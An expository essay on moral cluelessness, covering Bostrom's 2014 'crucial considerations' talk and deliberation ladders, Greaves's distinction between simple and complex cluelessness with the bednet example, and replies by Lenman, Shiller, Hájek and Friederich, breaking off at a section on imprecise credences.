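# Cluelessness about long-run effects: from Bostrom's crucial considerations to the choice of AI safety work

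## Bostrom's crucial considerations and the question of sign

In moral philosophy and decision theory, cluelessness means being unable to tell whether an action will make the world better or worse once all its effects count, including effects centuries away. Almost every action has such effects. A new road changes where people live, whom they meet and which children they have. Those children affect the world in turn, and after a few generations the unforeseen consequences may outweigh the ones the planners considered. Someone who cares mainly about family and neighbours can ignore this problem, but it is harder to ignore for anyone who wants to improve the world as a whole and gives future people the same weight as people alive now.

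Philosophers disagree about what such a person may rationally do. Some would act on a best estimate, however shaky. Others think a wide range of actions is permissible. A third group would set aside the effects they are clueless about and choose based on the rest. The dispute matters in practice to donors and researchers who choose their work for its long-run effects, including people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety.

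The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and led it until it closed in 2024. In July 2014 he gave an early warning in a talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, at a conference on effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good. He argued that people with this aim may be one undiscovered argument away from reversing their conclusions.

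### Credence, expected value and impartiality

The talk relies on a few standard ideas. One is that beliefs vary in strength. A person may be almost certain of living through the week but only fairly confident that Thursday's lecture will go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls this strength a degree of belief, or credence. Philosophers write it as a probability between 0 and 1.

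Credences enter into decisions through expected value, the average of an action's possible values, each weighted by its probability. For an action A with possible outcomes 1, 2 and so on,

EV(A) = P₁ × V₁ + P₂ × V₂ + …

where P₁ is the credence that A leads to outcome 1 and V₁ is the value of that outcome. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* concerns a walker who has to decide about an umbrella. The walker's credence in rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker does better, in expectation, to take it.

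New information may or may not change this result. If a forecast lowers the credence in rain to 0.55, leaving the umbrella behind is worth 4.5, and the walker should still take it. If the credence falls to 0.3, leaving it behind is worth 7, and the walker should leave it behind.

The walker weighs only personal comfort, whereas a consequentialist holds that the moral rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* separates this core claim from several others that classic utilitarians also accepted. Three of those make the view impartial: the consequences for all people or sentient beings count, not just for those who exist now; a benefit to one person matters as much as a similar benefit to any other; and whether one set of consequences is better than another does not depend on who is judging. Classic utilitarians made rightness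 depend on an act's actual consequences, which nobody can inspect beforehand, so a person deciding in advance has to work with expected value. For an impartial consequentialist, V in the formula is therefore the value of the world's whole future, and P is a credence about how that future will go.

### The broken compass and the ladder

Bostrom opens with the image of a hiker in a forest with a map, a compass and a heavy load of water. The hiker fine-tunes the bearing and works out how much water to pour away without running short, then looks more closely at the compass and sees that the magnet has come loose. The needle may have turned by any amount, so every earlier calculation that relied on reading it precisely is worthless.

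The loose magnet is a crucial consideration. Bostrom informally defines this as a consideration that, if taken into account, would overturn the conclusions one would otherwise reach about where to direct one's efforts. More loosely, he describes it as an idea or argument that might reveal the need for a major change of direction or priority. For utilitarians, he defines it more precisely as "a consideration that radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal." Here the standard of evaluation stays fixed, say the total welfare of everyone who will ever live. The subgoal is an overall plan for serving that standard, such as speeding up economic growth, and the consideration changes how much the plan is worth by that standard. Bostrom keeps the informal wording for wider use because an argument might also overturn utilitarianism itself.

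The definitions cover two different situations. A hiker who learned that the needle pointed exactly south would turn around, but the hiker with the loose magnet no longer knows which way to go. Most of Bostrom's worked examples reverse the previous conclusion, but they follow one another so quickly that the effect is close to that of the loose magnet.

Bostrom calls a sequence of crucial considerations a "deliberation ladder" when they bear on the same subgoal and push in opposing directions. One of his ladders concerns voting. A citizen should vote to put the better candidate in office; but a single vote almost never decides an election; but millions of lives depend on the result, so even a tiny chance of deciding it makes voting worthwhile; but if the election is close, about half the voters must be backing the wrong candidate, so either the candidates are equally good or voters' judgement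 is nearly worthless. He continues in this way for ten steps.

The more serious ladder is about whether to fund research on nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. Parts of the ladder come from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. The answer depends on existential risk, by which Bostrom means the risk that humanity goes extinct or that it survives but permanently wastes its potential.

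1. Nanotechnology could bring great benefits in medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. *Fund it.*
2. It could also give armies and terrorists new weapons of mass destruction, and so create an existential risk. *Do not fund it.*
3. If the technology is possible, somebody will almost certainly develop it sooner or later. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will do it, and the risk will be greater. *Fund it.*
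4. The advanced democracies are already ahead. Extra money would only get them there sooner and leave less time to prepare for the dangers. *Do not add funding.*
5. Hardly anyone is preparing, and serious preparation will start only when a massive project is under way. A project that starts earlier starts from a lower base of knowledge and so takes longer, which leaves more time for preparation. *Push as hard as possible now.*
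6. Preparation is not the only thing that affects the risk. Superintelligence (machine intelligence far beyond the human level) or ubiquitous surveillance might arrive first and remove or reduce the danger from nanotechnology. *Oppose extra funding.*
7. Opposition would antagonise the scientists in the field, and a small group has little influence over national budgets anyway. It could achieve more by befriending the scientists and encouraging safeguards. *Do not oppose funding.*

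The fifth step is the least intuitive, so an example with invented numbers may help. Suppose a project that starts today would take thirty years, while one that starts in ten years would take twenty-five, because science in general will have advanced. Starting today brings the technology five years sooner, in year 30 instead of year 35. But if people prepare only while a project is running, starting today also gives them thirty years to prepare instead of twenty-five. In both the fourth and fifth steps, what matters is time for preparation. The steps differ on the factual question of when people start to take a danger seriously.

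The sixth step depends on Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which is that humanity will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. If so, humanity will have to face both superintelligence and nanotechnology, and can choose only the order. If superintelligence comes first, people face its risks and then, with its help, a much smaller risk from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, they face its full risk and then the full risk of superintelligence, since nanotechnology does little to make superintelligence safe.

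The sequence has no natural end, and Bostrom's slides show the eighth step as a row of dots. A critic could reply that the individual steps are weaker than they look. The goodwill of nanotechnologists, for instance, might be a minor factor that doesn't reverse the conclusion. Bostrom does not try to show that each step is decisive, and he asked his audience not to argue over the details of the voting case. The general worry remains, because someone who stopped at the second, fourth or fifth step would have had a respectable argument for a policy that was wrong according to the next step. Anyone who stops at the seventh has to wonder how far to trust the conclusion reached there.

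### Why impartial aims are exposed

An ordinary person who wants a healthy family, a decent career and some rest meets few such reversals. Bostrom suggests this is partly because billions of people have pursued these goals, and feedback from their successes and failures has settled basic questions such as whether to eat. Evolution may also have shaped human preferences to fit opportunities that humans can recognise and use. A utilitarian, by contrast, is concerned with billions of years ahead, distant galaxies and civilisations far more advanced than any on Earth. Nobody has experience of most of what matters on that view, and feedback on whether a plan worked will not arrive in time.

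The goal itself is also hard to understand. If there is some chance that the universe is infinite, a utilitarian has to compare infinite quantities of good and bad. In his work on infinite ethics, Bostrom points out that adding or subtracting a finite amount leaves an infinite quantity unchanged, so it seems that no human action could change the total. An argument about how to repair utilitarianism could change what a utilitarian should do even if every prediction about the world stayed the same.

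Another explanation is that humanity may be fairly close to a turning point in history, perhaps the arrival of superintelligence. People would then be close enough to see some of what will shape the future, but too far away to see which actions would help. The turning point would matter more to a utilitarian, who weighs the future in proportion to its size, than to someone with personal aims, because few people value raising a thousand children a thousand times as much as raising one.

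Lastly, Bostrom suggests that thinkers have only recently acquired the conceptual tools for this kind of inquiry and have not finished using them. This explanation is more hopeful than the others because it implies that reversals should become rarer as people exhaust what the tools can find. If the reversals instead come from a lack of feedback about the far future, more decades of thought may not help much.

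### Sign before leverage

People who compare charitable causes usually ask about leverage, meaning how much good an extra hour or pound can do. Bostrom proposes first determining the sign of broad parameters, meaning whether it would be better to have more or less of each. This order makes sense because high leverage on a parameter does more harm if we have its sign wrong. More recently, Bostrom writes that people who miss a crucial consideration may waste their effort on trivial things, or may "unwittingly be making things worse."

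Computer chess supplies his model for this. A program cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, because the possibilities multiply too fast. It looks some moves ahead and then scores the resulting position with a simple formula:

score = c₁ × material + c₂ × mobility + c₃ × king safety + c₄ × centre control + …

The weights c₁, c₂ and so on in a chess scoring formula come from the experience of chess masters or from machine learning. Economists do something similar when they judge policies by output, employment, equality and the state of the environment. For a utilitarian, Bostrom suggests "maxipok" as a rule of thumb: maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any that avoids existential catastrophe. Since that is still too remote to guide a particular decision, he breaks it down into wisdom, international coordination and the order in which technologies arrive.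 The chess analogy shows why people need a scoring formula, but it gives them no reason to trust one for the future of civilisation, because nobody can test its weights over thousands of games as chess players can.

A useful parameter, or "signpost", must meet two requirements that are in tension. We must be able to tell whether a given action increases it, and we must have strong reason to be sure of its sign, meaning whether more of it is good or bad. Expected value has an obvious sign, but knowing that we want more of it doesn't tell us which actions to take. The number of people in a lecture room is easy to count and raise, but nobody knows whether raising it is good for the world. Bostrom's own candidates lie between these extremes, and he called them very tentative.

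| Bostrom's answer in 2014 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| More or faster | Solutions to the problem of controlling AI; the lead of the front-running AI project over its rivals; biological enhancement of human cognition; international peace and cooperation; the effective altruism movement |
| Less or slower | Computer hardware; AI (a little slower than by default); nanotechnology; with less confidence, synthetic biology and the emulation of whole brains on computers |
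| Unclear | Economic growth; prevention of small and medium-sized catastrophes |

He wanted slower progress in hardware because faster computers would probably bring AI sooner, with less time to prepare, and because abundant computing power might let people build AI without understanding what they were doing. He granted that this is no knockdown argument. Someone who expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity shortly might want AI as soon as possible. He favoured a long lead for the front-runner because its developers could then afford to slow down at the end and add safety measures. The doubt about catastrophe prevention is that a small disaster might prompt better safeguards against a larger one, and a civilisation that had collapsed and recovered might be either more or less likely to survive later dangers. (An older transcript on Bostrom's website has him calling such prevention good;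 the slides and the corrected transcript leave the sign open.)

Nanotechnology has a minus sign in the list, although the ladder ended with the advice not to oppose its funding. These are compatible because the sign concerns whether slower progress would be better if nothing had to be given up to get it, while the ladder's last step concerns what a small group achieves by campaigning for slower progress. A person can know the sign of a parameter and still be unsure about every available way of acting on it.

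The difficulty applies even to ordinary acts. Bostrom imagines a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list so that nobody has to type in each colleague's address for an announcement. The list's main effect might be a slight contribution to AI research. It might also add very slightly to economic growth, and Bostrom could not determine whether that growth is good or bad overall. He said the secretary may well have made the world worse in expectation. That verdict can be no firmer than the tentative judgement that AI should come more slowly, without which nobody can say whether the list did good or harm.

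The sign can also depend on whose interests count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers only people who are already alive. In its simplest model, they have on average 40 more years to live without superintelligence and about 1,400 if it arrives safely and ends ageing. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, a launch raises their life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97 percent. The paper's more elaborate models often favour developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Bostrom draws no policy advice from this and leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work, so the paper does not retract his 2014 answer. It also lists many ways in which a pause in AI development could backfire, for instance by driving the work to less cooperative countries,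 and each could be another step on a ladder.

### Remedies without a theory

Near the end of the talk, Bostrom asked what people can do if they suspect that there are crucial considerations nobody has found yet. He named insects and future AI systems as places to look. If insects are sentient, they are so numerous that the effects of human policies on them might outweigh the effects on humans. The same could be true of the vast numbers of small processes running inside future AI systems, if any of them have moral status. Bostrom said he didn't have "a crisp answer" to what people should do in the meantime, but he offered a few partial remedies.

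People should avoid hasty action, especially action they cannot undo, and invest in analysis that might turn up the missing considerations. They should also respond less strongly to each new argument than seems warranted, because if new crucial considerations have kept appearing, the latest one probably changes expected values less than it first seems to. Bostrom's slides describe this advice with a term from computer chess, "quiescence search", a method by which a program looks further ahead when a position is unsettled, so that it does not score the board in the middle of an exchange of pieces.

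Two other remedies draw on values besides impartial welfare. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true can imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, then do what the delegates would agree on. Someone whose altruistic reasoning keeps reversing its conclusions can give more weight to near-term and convenient aims, including self-interested ones, until the reasoning settles. Neither remedy offers much to someone certain of impartial consequentialism, who has no other values to draw on.

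Bostrom's last suggestion was to build civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely about such questions, with less emphasis on gaining power and more on being disposed to use it well. This seemed "robustly desirable" to him, though he conceded that a further crucial consideration could prove him wrong.

These habits are sensible, but they are not a theory of rational choice. The advice to react less strongly to a new argument does not specify how much less, and pausing to analyze is itself a choice with long-run effects. Bostrom's sharper definition assumes that a plan has one expected value before the new consideration and another after it. The walker with the umbrella can use the formula with a credence of 0.6 or 0.3. Suppose instead that the barometer turns out to be broken, and that two experienced friends give opposite forecasts for reasons the walker does not know how to compare. The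 walker then has no obvious credence to use, and the talk does not settle whether it is rational to pick one anyway, to treat both choices as permissible, or to decide on some other ground. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, later made the problem more precise by separating cases in which the unknown effects are evenly matched from cases like this one, in which there are specific reasons on both sides.

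## Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers worried about unknown effects well before Bostrom's talk. James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) argued that if consequences decide what is right, people can hardly ever tell whether they are acting rightly. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves accepted much of Lenman's picture of the future but rejected his conclusion. She thought the cases he and others had discussed posed no problem, but that a different kind of case, common in charitable giving, might.

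### Lenman's argument

Lenman's best-known example takes place in southern Germany around 100 BC. A bandit called Richard raids a village and kills everyone except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If Richard had killed her too, Hitler would never have existed, so someone who judges acts by all their consequences may have to say that Richard should not have spared her.

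Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, explains why Angie is not a special case. The number of places in a family tree doubles with each generation back, so a hundred generations back there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Far fewer people were alive then, so the same people must fill many places. Most people of Angie's time who had descendants in the twentieth century therefore had Hitler among them. Effects spread forwards in much the same way. If an act changes a few of the people in one generation, it changes on average at least twice as many in the next, then four times, then eight. Philosophers call acts that change who will exist "identity-affecting".

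A handout for a 2009 ethics course, MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, breaks the argument into steps, which run roughly as follows.

1. Identity-affecting acts normally have vast effects that nobody can trace. So do acts that merely lead to identity-affecting acts.
2. Many of the most important acts, and a great many trivial ones, are of these kinds. Their foreseeable effects are a tiny part of their actual effects.
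3. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
4. So if consequentialism is true, people can hardly ever tell whether they are acting rightly.
5. Hitler's decision to start the Holocaust changed who would exist on an enormous scale. If consequentialism is true, hardly anyone can tell whether it was wrong.
6. But everyone can tell that it was wrong, so consequentialism is false.

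The handout also lists some replies. Perhaps history depends less on individuals than Lenman supposes, and something like the Holocaust would have happened without Hitler. Or perhaps a known reason counts just as much when there are also unknown ones, since a human life does not lose value because other lives are at stake. A more ambitious reply changes step 3 so that consequentialists judge an act by the consequences a person could reasonably expect. Lenman anticipated this reply and argued that such a rule could be justified only if it actually produced the best results, which nobody can know either. But a consequentialist could answer that expected consequences are themselves the standard of rightness, and need no justification from actual results.

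Lenman aimed his argument at consequentialism, but Greaves thinks the problem applies much more widely, because any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences. The problem may be even worse for some alternatives to consequentialism. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, cites an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that a morality with a strong rule against causing harm may forbid everything, since almost any act will eventually cause some serious harm.

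### Ripples and random walks

If distant effects were very small, or if they balanced out, people could compare only the effects they can foresee. In 1903 G. E. Moore tentatively suggested that they are small. He thought an act makes a prominent difference nearby but only trifling differences later, as its effects mix with those of countless other events. In 1973 J. J. C. Smart wrote more confidently that remote consequences "rapidly approximate to zero like the furthermost ripples on a pond".

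Greaves answers with an everyday example in which she stops on her way home from work to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them get everywhere at a slightly different time than they otherwise would have, so they delay some people by a few seconds and let others pass sooner. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds almost certainly means a different sperm fertilises the egg. A different child grows up, does different things and has different children. The number of people affected grows with each generation, and the difference between one child's life and another's will usually matter far more than one safe crossing.

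Greaves assumes for simplicity that the world is deterministic, so that each act leads to exactly one future. Shiller argues that a version of Moore's idea is true if chance events are common. In that case, an act leaves open a huge number of possible futures, each with some probability. Richard's mercy made it possible for Hitler to be born, but it may have barely changed the chance that some genocidal dictator would rule in the twentieth century. Similarly, putting the three of diamonds on top of a pack before a fair shuffle makes it no more likely to end up on top.

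Shiller illustrates this with two coins, one of which lands heads 98 percent of the time and the other tails 98 percent of the time. Someone picks a coin and makes a hundred tosses, switching coins whenever a toss goes against the current coin's bias. The starting coin strongly affects the early tosses, but the chance that the hundredth toss matches its bias is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 51 percent. If history contains enough such reversals, the choice between two ordinary acts will barely change the probabilities of good and bad futures.

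This is a serious defence of Moore, but it depends on how much genuine chance there is in the world, which physics has not settled. The defence also covers only routine acts with no tendency to start a lasting trend. Shiller accepts that some acts do have such a tendency, and people who try to improve the long-run future hope that their own acts do.

The other old reply is that distant effects are large but cancel out. Dale Dorsey found this plausible on its face, though he saw no evidence for it, and Tyler Cowen thought it an adequate answer at least for very important acts. Greaves objects that it gets the mathematics wrong. Suppose that an act has n unforeseen effects, each of which makes the world either one unit better or one unit worse, with equal probability and independently of the others. Their total is

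Sₙ = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ

where each Z is +1 or −1. Mathematicians call this a random walk, because it also describes someone who tosses a coin before every step to decide whether to go left or right.

The average of Sₙ is zero, since left and right are equally likely. Squaring the sum shows how far from zero the walker usually ends up. The square has n terms such as Z₁ × Z₁, which always equal 1, and many terms such as Z₁ × Z₂, which are equally often +1 and −1 and so average zero. The average of Sₙ² is therefore n, and the walker's typical distance from the start is about √n. The average distance is a little less, about 0.8 × √n, which is about 8 units after 100 steps, 80 after 10,000, and 800 after a million.

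The walker sometimes returns to the starting point, but the chance of being exactly there after 10,000 steps is below 1 percent. Cancellation probably seems plausible because the distance from the start shrinks as a proportion of the number of steps, from 8 percent after 100 to 0.08 percent after a million. But a consequentialist needs to know the distance itself. If helping the old lady is worth one unit and has 10,000 later effects of one unit each, there is about a 49.6 percent chance that those effects will make helping her the worse choice overall.

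Greaves therefore agrees with Lenman about actual consequences. She concludes that nobody can be justified in having a credence much above 50 percent that one act will turn out better than another.

Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, thinks the problem is more than ignorance of the consequences. If you help the old lady instead of going to the pub, your trip to the pub never happens, so it has no consequences. At most there are consequences it *would* have had, and Hájek doubts there is any fact about what they are. In a world with genuine chance, nobody can truthfully say that the next coin toss would have landed heads if you had gone to the pub. Even in a deterministic world, "if you had gone to the pub" does not specify whether you would have walked in 17 or 18 milliseconds after a given second, and that difference could change which children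 come into existence. If Hájek is right, there is often no truth about which of two acts would have had the better consequences, and consequentialists have even more reason to look for a different standard.

### The answer from expected value

Greaves's solution is to distinguish objective from subjective betterness. One act is *objectively* better than another if its consequences are in fact better, and *subjectively* better if its consequences have higher expected value given the person's credences when choosing. Lenman's argument shows that people are clueless about objective betterness, but they can still be guided by subjective betterness if the unforeseen effects make no difference to it.

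In a case like that of the old lady, Greaves argues, they make none. It is possible that helping her will lead, by some long chain of accidents, to an extra murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. But for each such story there is a matching one, exactly as plausible, in which walking past her has that result. Let p be the credence that helping leads to the dictator and walking past does not. The credence that walking past leads to the dictator and helping does not is then also p. If the dictator would make the world worse by D, the difference this possibility makes to the comparison is

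p × D − p × D = 0

however large D may be. If every unforeseen effect has a matching story of this kind, only the foreseeable effects are left, and they favour helping.

In a random walk, too, the walker's average position stays at zero while the average distance from zero keeps growing. Likewise, unforeseen effects can dominate the actual difference between two acts but contribute nothing to the expected difference. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and does not think it should trouble anyone.

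Fred Feldman argued that using expected value makes the problem harder, because nobody can work out the expected value of an act across the whole future. Greaves replies that choosing between two acts requires only the difference between their expected values, so whatever they have in common can be ignored.

Lenman's stronger objection is that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which requires a person whose evidence favours none of several possibilities over the others to give them all the same credence. The principle seems obviously right for a coin when all you know is that it has two sides. As a general rule, however, it leads to contradictions, because there is more than one way to divide up the possibilities. Suppose that someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each book has a cover of a single colour. If the possibilities are "red" and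 "not red", the principle gives red a credence of 1/2. If they are red, blue, yellow and so on through n colours, it gives red 1/n. Philosophers call this the problem of multiple partitions.

Greaves doubts that there is a natural list of colours, because it is unclear whether turquoise should count separately from blue and green. The problem is worse for continuous quantities. Suppose a square's sides are between 0 and 2 metres long. If every length is equally likely, the chance that the sides are shorter than 1 metre is 1/2. But the area is between 0 and 4 square metres, and if every area is equally likely, the chance that it is below 1 square metre is 1/4. Both conditions pick out the same squares, and neither length nor area is the more natural way to describe them.

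Many philosophers have given up the principle altogether because of such cases, but Greaves thinks this goes too far. The contradictions show that the unrestricted principle is false, but some narrower version may still be true. Almost any true principle, she points out, is a special case of some natural generalisation that is false. People also rely on indifference in science. A doctor estimating the probability that a patient has a disease, given a test result, needs a starting probability, and statisticians often choose one that favours no possibility over the others. Someone who refused to reason this way would have no grounds for following the doctor's advice.

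Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, had reached a similar position on more pessimistic grounds. She held that nobody can give the principle an independent defence, but that practical rationality as a whole would collapse without it, so its weakness is not a problem for consequentialists in particular.

Greaves admits that she cannot state the correct restricted principle. She relies on the intuition that the matching stories about the old lady are a clear case for it, whatever its exact form. The intuition is a good one, and the problem of partitions causes less trouble here than with the books. Exchanging "helping" and "walking past" turns each story into its match however finely one divides up the possible futures, so a finer division does not favour either act. This does require that the two acts be interchangeable as far as the distant future is concerned.

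### Reasons on both sides

Greaves's second kind of case is one in which the acts are not interchangeable. She calls it complex cluelessness, and it arises for a pair of acts when three conditions hold:

1. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of act A would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of act B.
2. There are also some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of B would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of A.
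3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

She concedes that "some reasons" and "systematically" are less precise than one would like, and uses an example to clarify them. The Against Malaria Foundation gives out free insecticide-treated bednets. At the time, charity evaluators consistently ranked it among the charities that did the most good per dollar. Their standard calculation counted only the malaria deaths that the nets prevent among children under five. Those benefits alone were enough to put the foundation near the top, but preventing a child's death has many other effects.

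The most obvious indirect effects concern the size of the population. A child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years, and may go on to have children. Lower child mortality also affects how many children other parents in the area have. This might offset the increase, and researchers have tried to estimate by how much. If the population does grow overall, the extra people might put more pressure on land, water and the climate, or they might bring more workers, more ideas and more lives worth living. Greaves thinks it sounds callous to say that overpopulation makes the indirect effects bad enough to outweigh the lives saved, but she does not think anyone can dismiss the idea or be confident that it is true.

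Bednet programmes may also have political effects. Greaves cites Emily Clough's worry that when outsiders pay for basic health services, governments of poor countries may do less to provide good healthcare, and their citizens may stop demanding it. A bednet programme could then save lives now but leave the country with a worse health system later.

Some invented numbers show why this matters for a donor. Suppose that a donation does 1 unit of direct good, and that its indirect effects will be worth either +10 or −10. If p is the credence that they are good, the expected value of the donation is

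1 + 10 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 20p − 9

The donation is worth +1 if p is 0.5 and −1 if p is 0.4, so the donor has to know whether the correct credence is above or below 0.45. Arguments about population and politics are not that precise.

A rule that required p to be exactly 0.5 would solve the donor's problem, but Greaves sees no basis for one here. In her example of a simple case, moving your hand to the left might set off a hurricane in Bangladesh, which leads to an uprising and eventually to democratic reform. Keeping your hand still might do the same, and nothing makes either story more likely. The same swap fails for bednets, because it turns "giving out nets will raise the population by keeping children alive" into "not giving out nets will raise the population by keeping children alive", which is absurd. The reasons for expecting harm from bednets differ in kind from the reasons for expecting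 good. They are balanced only in the very abstract sense that there are some on each side, and no plausible principle requires people to divide their credence equally whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

Even an equal division would not be enough unless the possible harm and good were also the same size, which the donor cannot infer from being indifferent about whether the indirect effects are good or bad. If the bad outcome in the example were worth −15 and the good one +10, a credence of 0.5 in each would give the donation an expected value of −1.5.

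Greaves thinks many people recognise this situation. Some who find effective altruism attractive give little or nothing, because they want more assurance that their donations do good. Others hedge by giving a moderate amount. She distinguishes both groups from people who oppose saving children's lives because they believe the world is already overpopulated. Those people may be mistaken, but they are not clueless, since they think they know whether saving lives does more good than harm.

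### Does the distinction hold?

Greaves herself raises the difficulty that many ordinary choices meet her three conditions, yet most people make them without feeling that they have no rational basis for choosing. A government considering war or higher taxes for education has reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. So does a person choosing a degree course, deciding whether to have children or wondering whether to give up caffeine. Someone who could not decide whenever the arguments were inconclusive would seem ill. Most people use what Greaves calls "sensible judgment" and accept that the result will be somewhat arbitrary.

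She concludes that either the unease of would-be donors is also excessive, or the three conditions fail to capture what makes their situation uncomfortable. Donors may feel more uneasy partly because private choices are easier to live with. A student who picks the wrong course soon finds out, and can rely on personal taste when the arguments are inconclusive. A donor who wants only to do the most good has neither advantage, and makes an optional sacrifice for a benefit that may not exist. But this does not explain the case of war, where the stakes are enormous, the effects last for generations and politicians still argue as if good judgement could settle the matter. A lack of worry is also not good evidence that there is nothing to worry about, because people may have become used to a problem that affects nearly everything they do.

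Another difficulty is that the standard example of simple cluelessness may not be simple. People who see someone help an old lady may come to think of kindness as more normal and be kinder themselves, and their example may influence others in turn. The matching story, in which people become kinder because they saw someone walk past her, is much less plausible. On the other side, kinder people might give more to charities that save lives, which might increase the population, and the effects of that are uncertain, as they are with the bednets. These reasons are weak and speculative, but they point in different directions and it is not clear how to weigh them.

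Friederich makes a related criticism. If you help the old lady, you are more likely to be her friend in five years, to have met her children, or to have fallen in love with her son, so it is false that every later effect is equally likely whichever way you choose. Friederich proposes a looser definition, in which a case is simple if there is no reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of either act would systematically tend to be *substantially* better. This fits the example more closely, but it makes the difference between simple and complex cases a matter of degree, because someone has to decide how weak a reason must be to be ignored.

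Comparing helping the old lady on Monday with helping her on Tuesday makes the example purer. That removes most of the differences, but a critic could still point out that traffic and people's moods vary with the day of the week. A discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), concludes that the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. A critic could instead argue that if even helping an old lady across the road is a complex case, and people are right to do it, then perhaps complex cases in general do not call for special treatment.

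Friederich proposes that simple cluelessness typically comes from sensitive causal connections, and complex cluelessness from suspected insensitive ones. An insensitive connection holds under a wide range of conditions. For example, flicking a switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather and whoever is in the room, and smoking causes cancer in people with very different genes and habits. A sensitive connection holds only if countless details are exactly right. Suppose a child called Max exists because his parents met on the day Greaves's good deed held up traffic. He would not have existed without her help, or without innumerable other small events that day.

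The match is imperfect, as Friederich shows with the example of a traveller who has to catch a boat and comes to a fork in the road with no signpost. Her choice of road reliably affects whether she catches the boat, but she has no reason to prefer either road, so her cluelessness is simple. Friederich also suggests that it is arbitrary to single out the good deed as "the" cause of Max's existence. That is true, but it would not satisfy a consequentialist, who compares whole futures and needs no main cause. The more useful lesson is that nobody can have much reason to expect a connection to favour one act if it depends on countless unknown details, but people can have evidence, including conflicting evidence, about a connection that would hold under many conditions, as the effect of child survival on population might.

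So there is probably no sharp line between simple and complex cluelessness, but the difference is large enough to matter. Any reason to expect better distant effects from Tuesday's good deed than from Monday's is so slight that it could hardly outweigh an obvious benefit on Monday. The reasons are not so slight for the bednets, because the disputed effects come from what the programme is meant to do.

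### From undiscovered arguments to unweighable ones

Greaves and Bostrom describe different problems, and Greaves does not cite Bostrom in the paper or present it as a reply to him. Bostrom is mainly concerned with arguments that nobody has found yet. Someone who has climbed seven steps of a deliberation ladder has a definite conclusion but worries that the eighth step will overturn it. Greaves's donor has already heard the arguments about population, fertility and politics, and still has no conclusion.

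The problems overlap where the steps of a ladder are known but none is decisive. In Bostrom's nanotechnology example, one step is that extra funding would leave less time to prepare for the dangers, and the next is that an early start would leave more. He presents the later step as overturning the earlier one. But if there is no way to tell which effect is stronger, the two steps are reasons on opposite sides, and a funder who has to choose is in the position Greaves describes. Bostrom also uses the term "crucial consideration component" for an argument, idea or piece of data that changes nothing by itself but has a substantial chance of doing so once someone finds the missing piece.

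Greaves's version of the problem has several advantages. It applies to a choice between two particular acts, so one can check whether her conditions hold. It avoids examples about butterflies and accidental dictators, which make cluelessness look like a trick. It shows that the problem affects a donor who only wants to protect children from malaria, as well as people planning for the distant future. It also distinguishes ignorance that more research could reduce from the difficulty of weighing what is already known. Better data on fertility would help the donor, but even a perfect population forecast would not settle whether a larger population is good. Bostrom's advice to keep looking for missing arguments is less useful to someone who cannot compare the arguments already found.

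Greaves's conditions largely leave out undiscovered arguments. They require a person to already have reasons on both sides, which excludes someone who knows only arguments for a plan but suspects that an unknown argument would reverse them. Bostrom's ladders also cast doubt on treating unknown arguments as a simple case, in which an undiscovered argument for the plan is as likely as one against it. The new arguments in these ladders keep counting against whatever conclusion people had reached at the time. A person who notices that pattern has some reason to be less confident in the present conclusion, but cannot say what the next argument will be or how much it will matter.

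Greaves also leaves open what a person in a complex case may rationally do. She takes seriously the sceptical reply that such a person should settle on a credence and maximise expected value as usual, in which case there is nothing special about cluelessness. She tentatively suggests instead that the evidence in these cases does not support any single credence, and that a rational person should have a range of credences.

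## Imprecise credences and the loss of rankings

The idea of a range of credences is older than the debate about cluelessness. The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce defended it for any situation in which the evidence is too thin or too mixed to support a single number. But a person with many probability functions has many expected values for each option, so the options may no longer form a ranking.

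### The case for a set of probabilities

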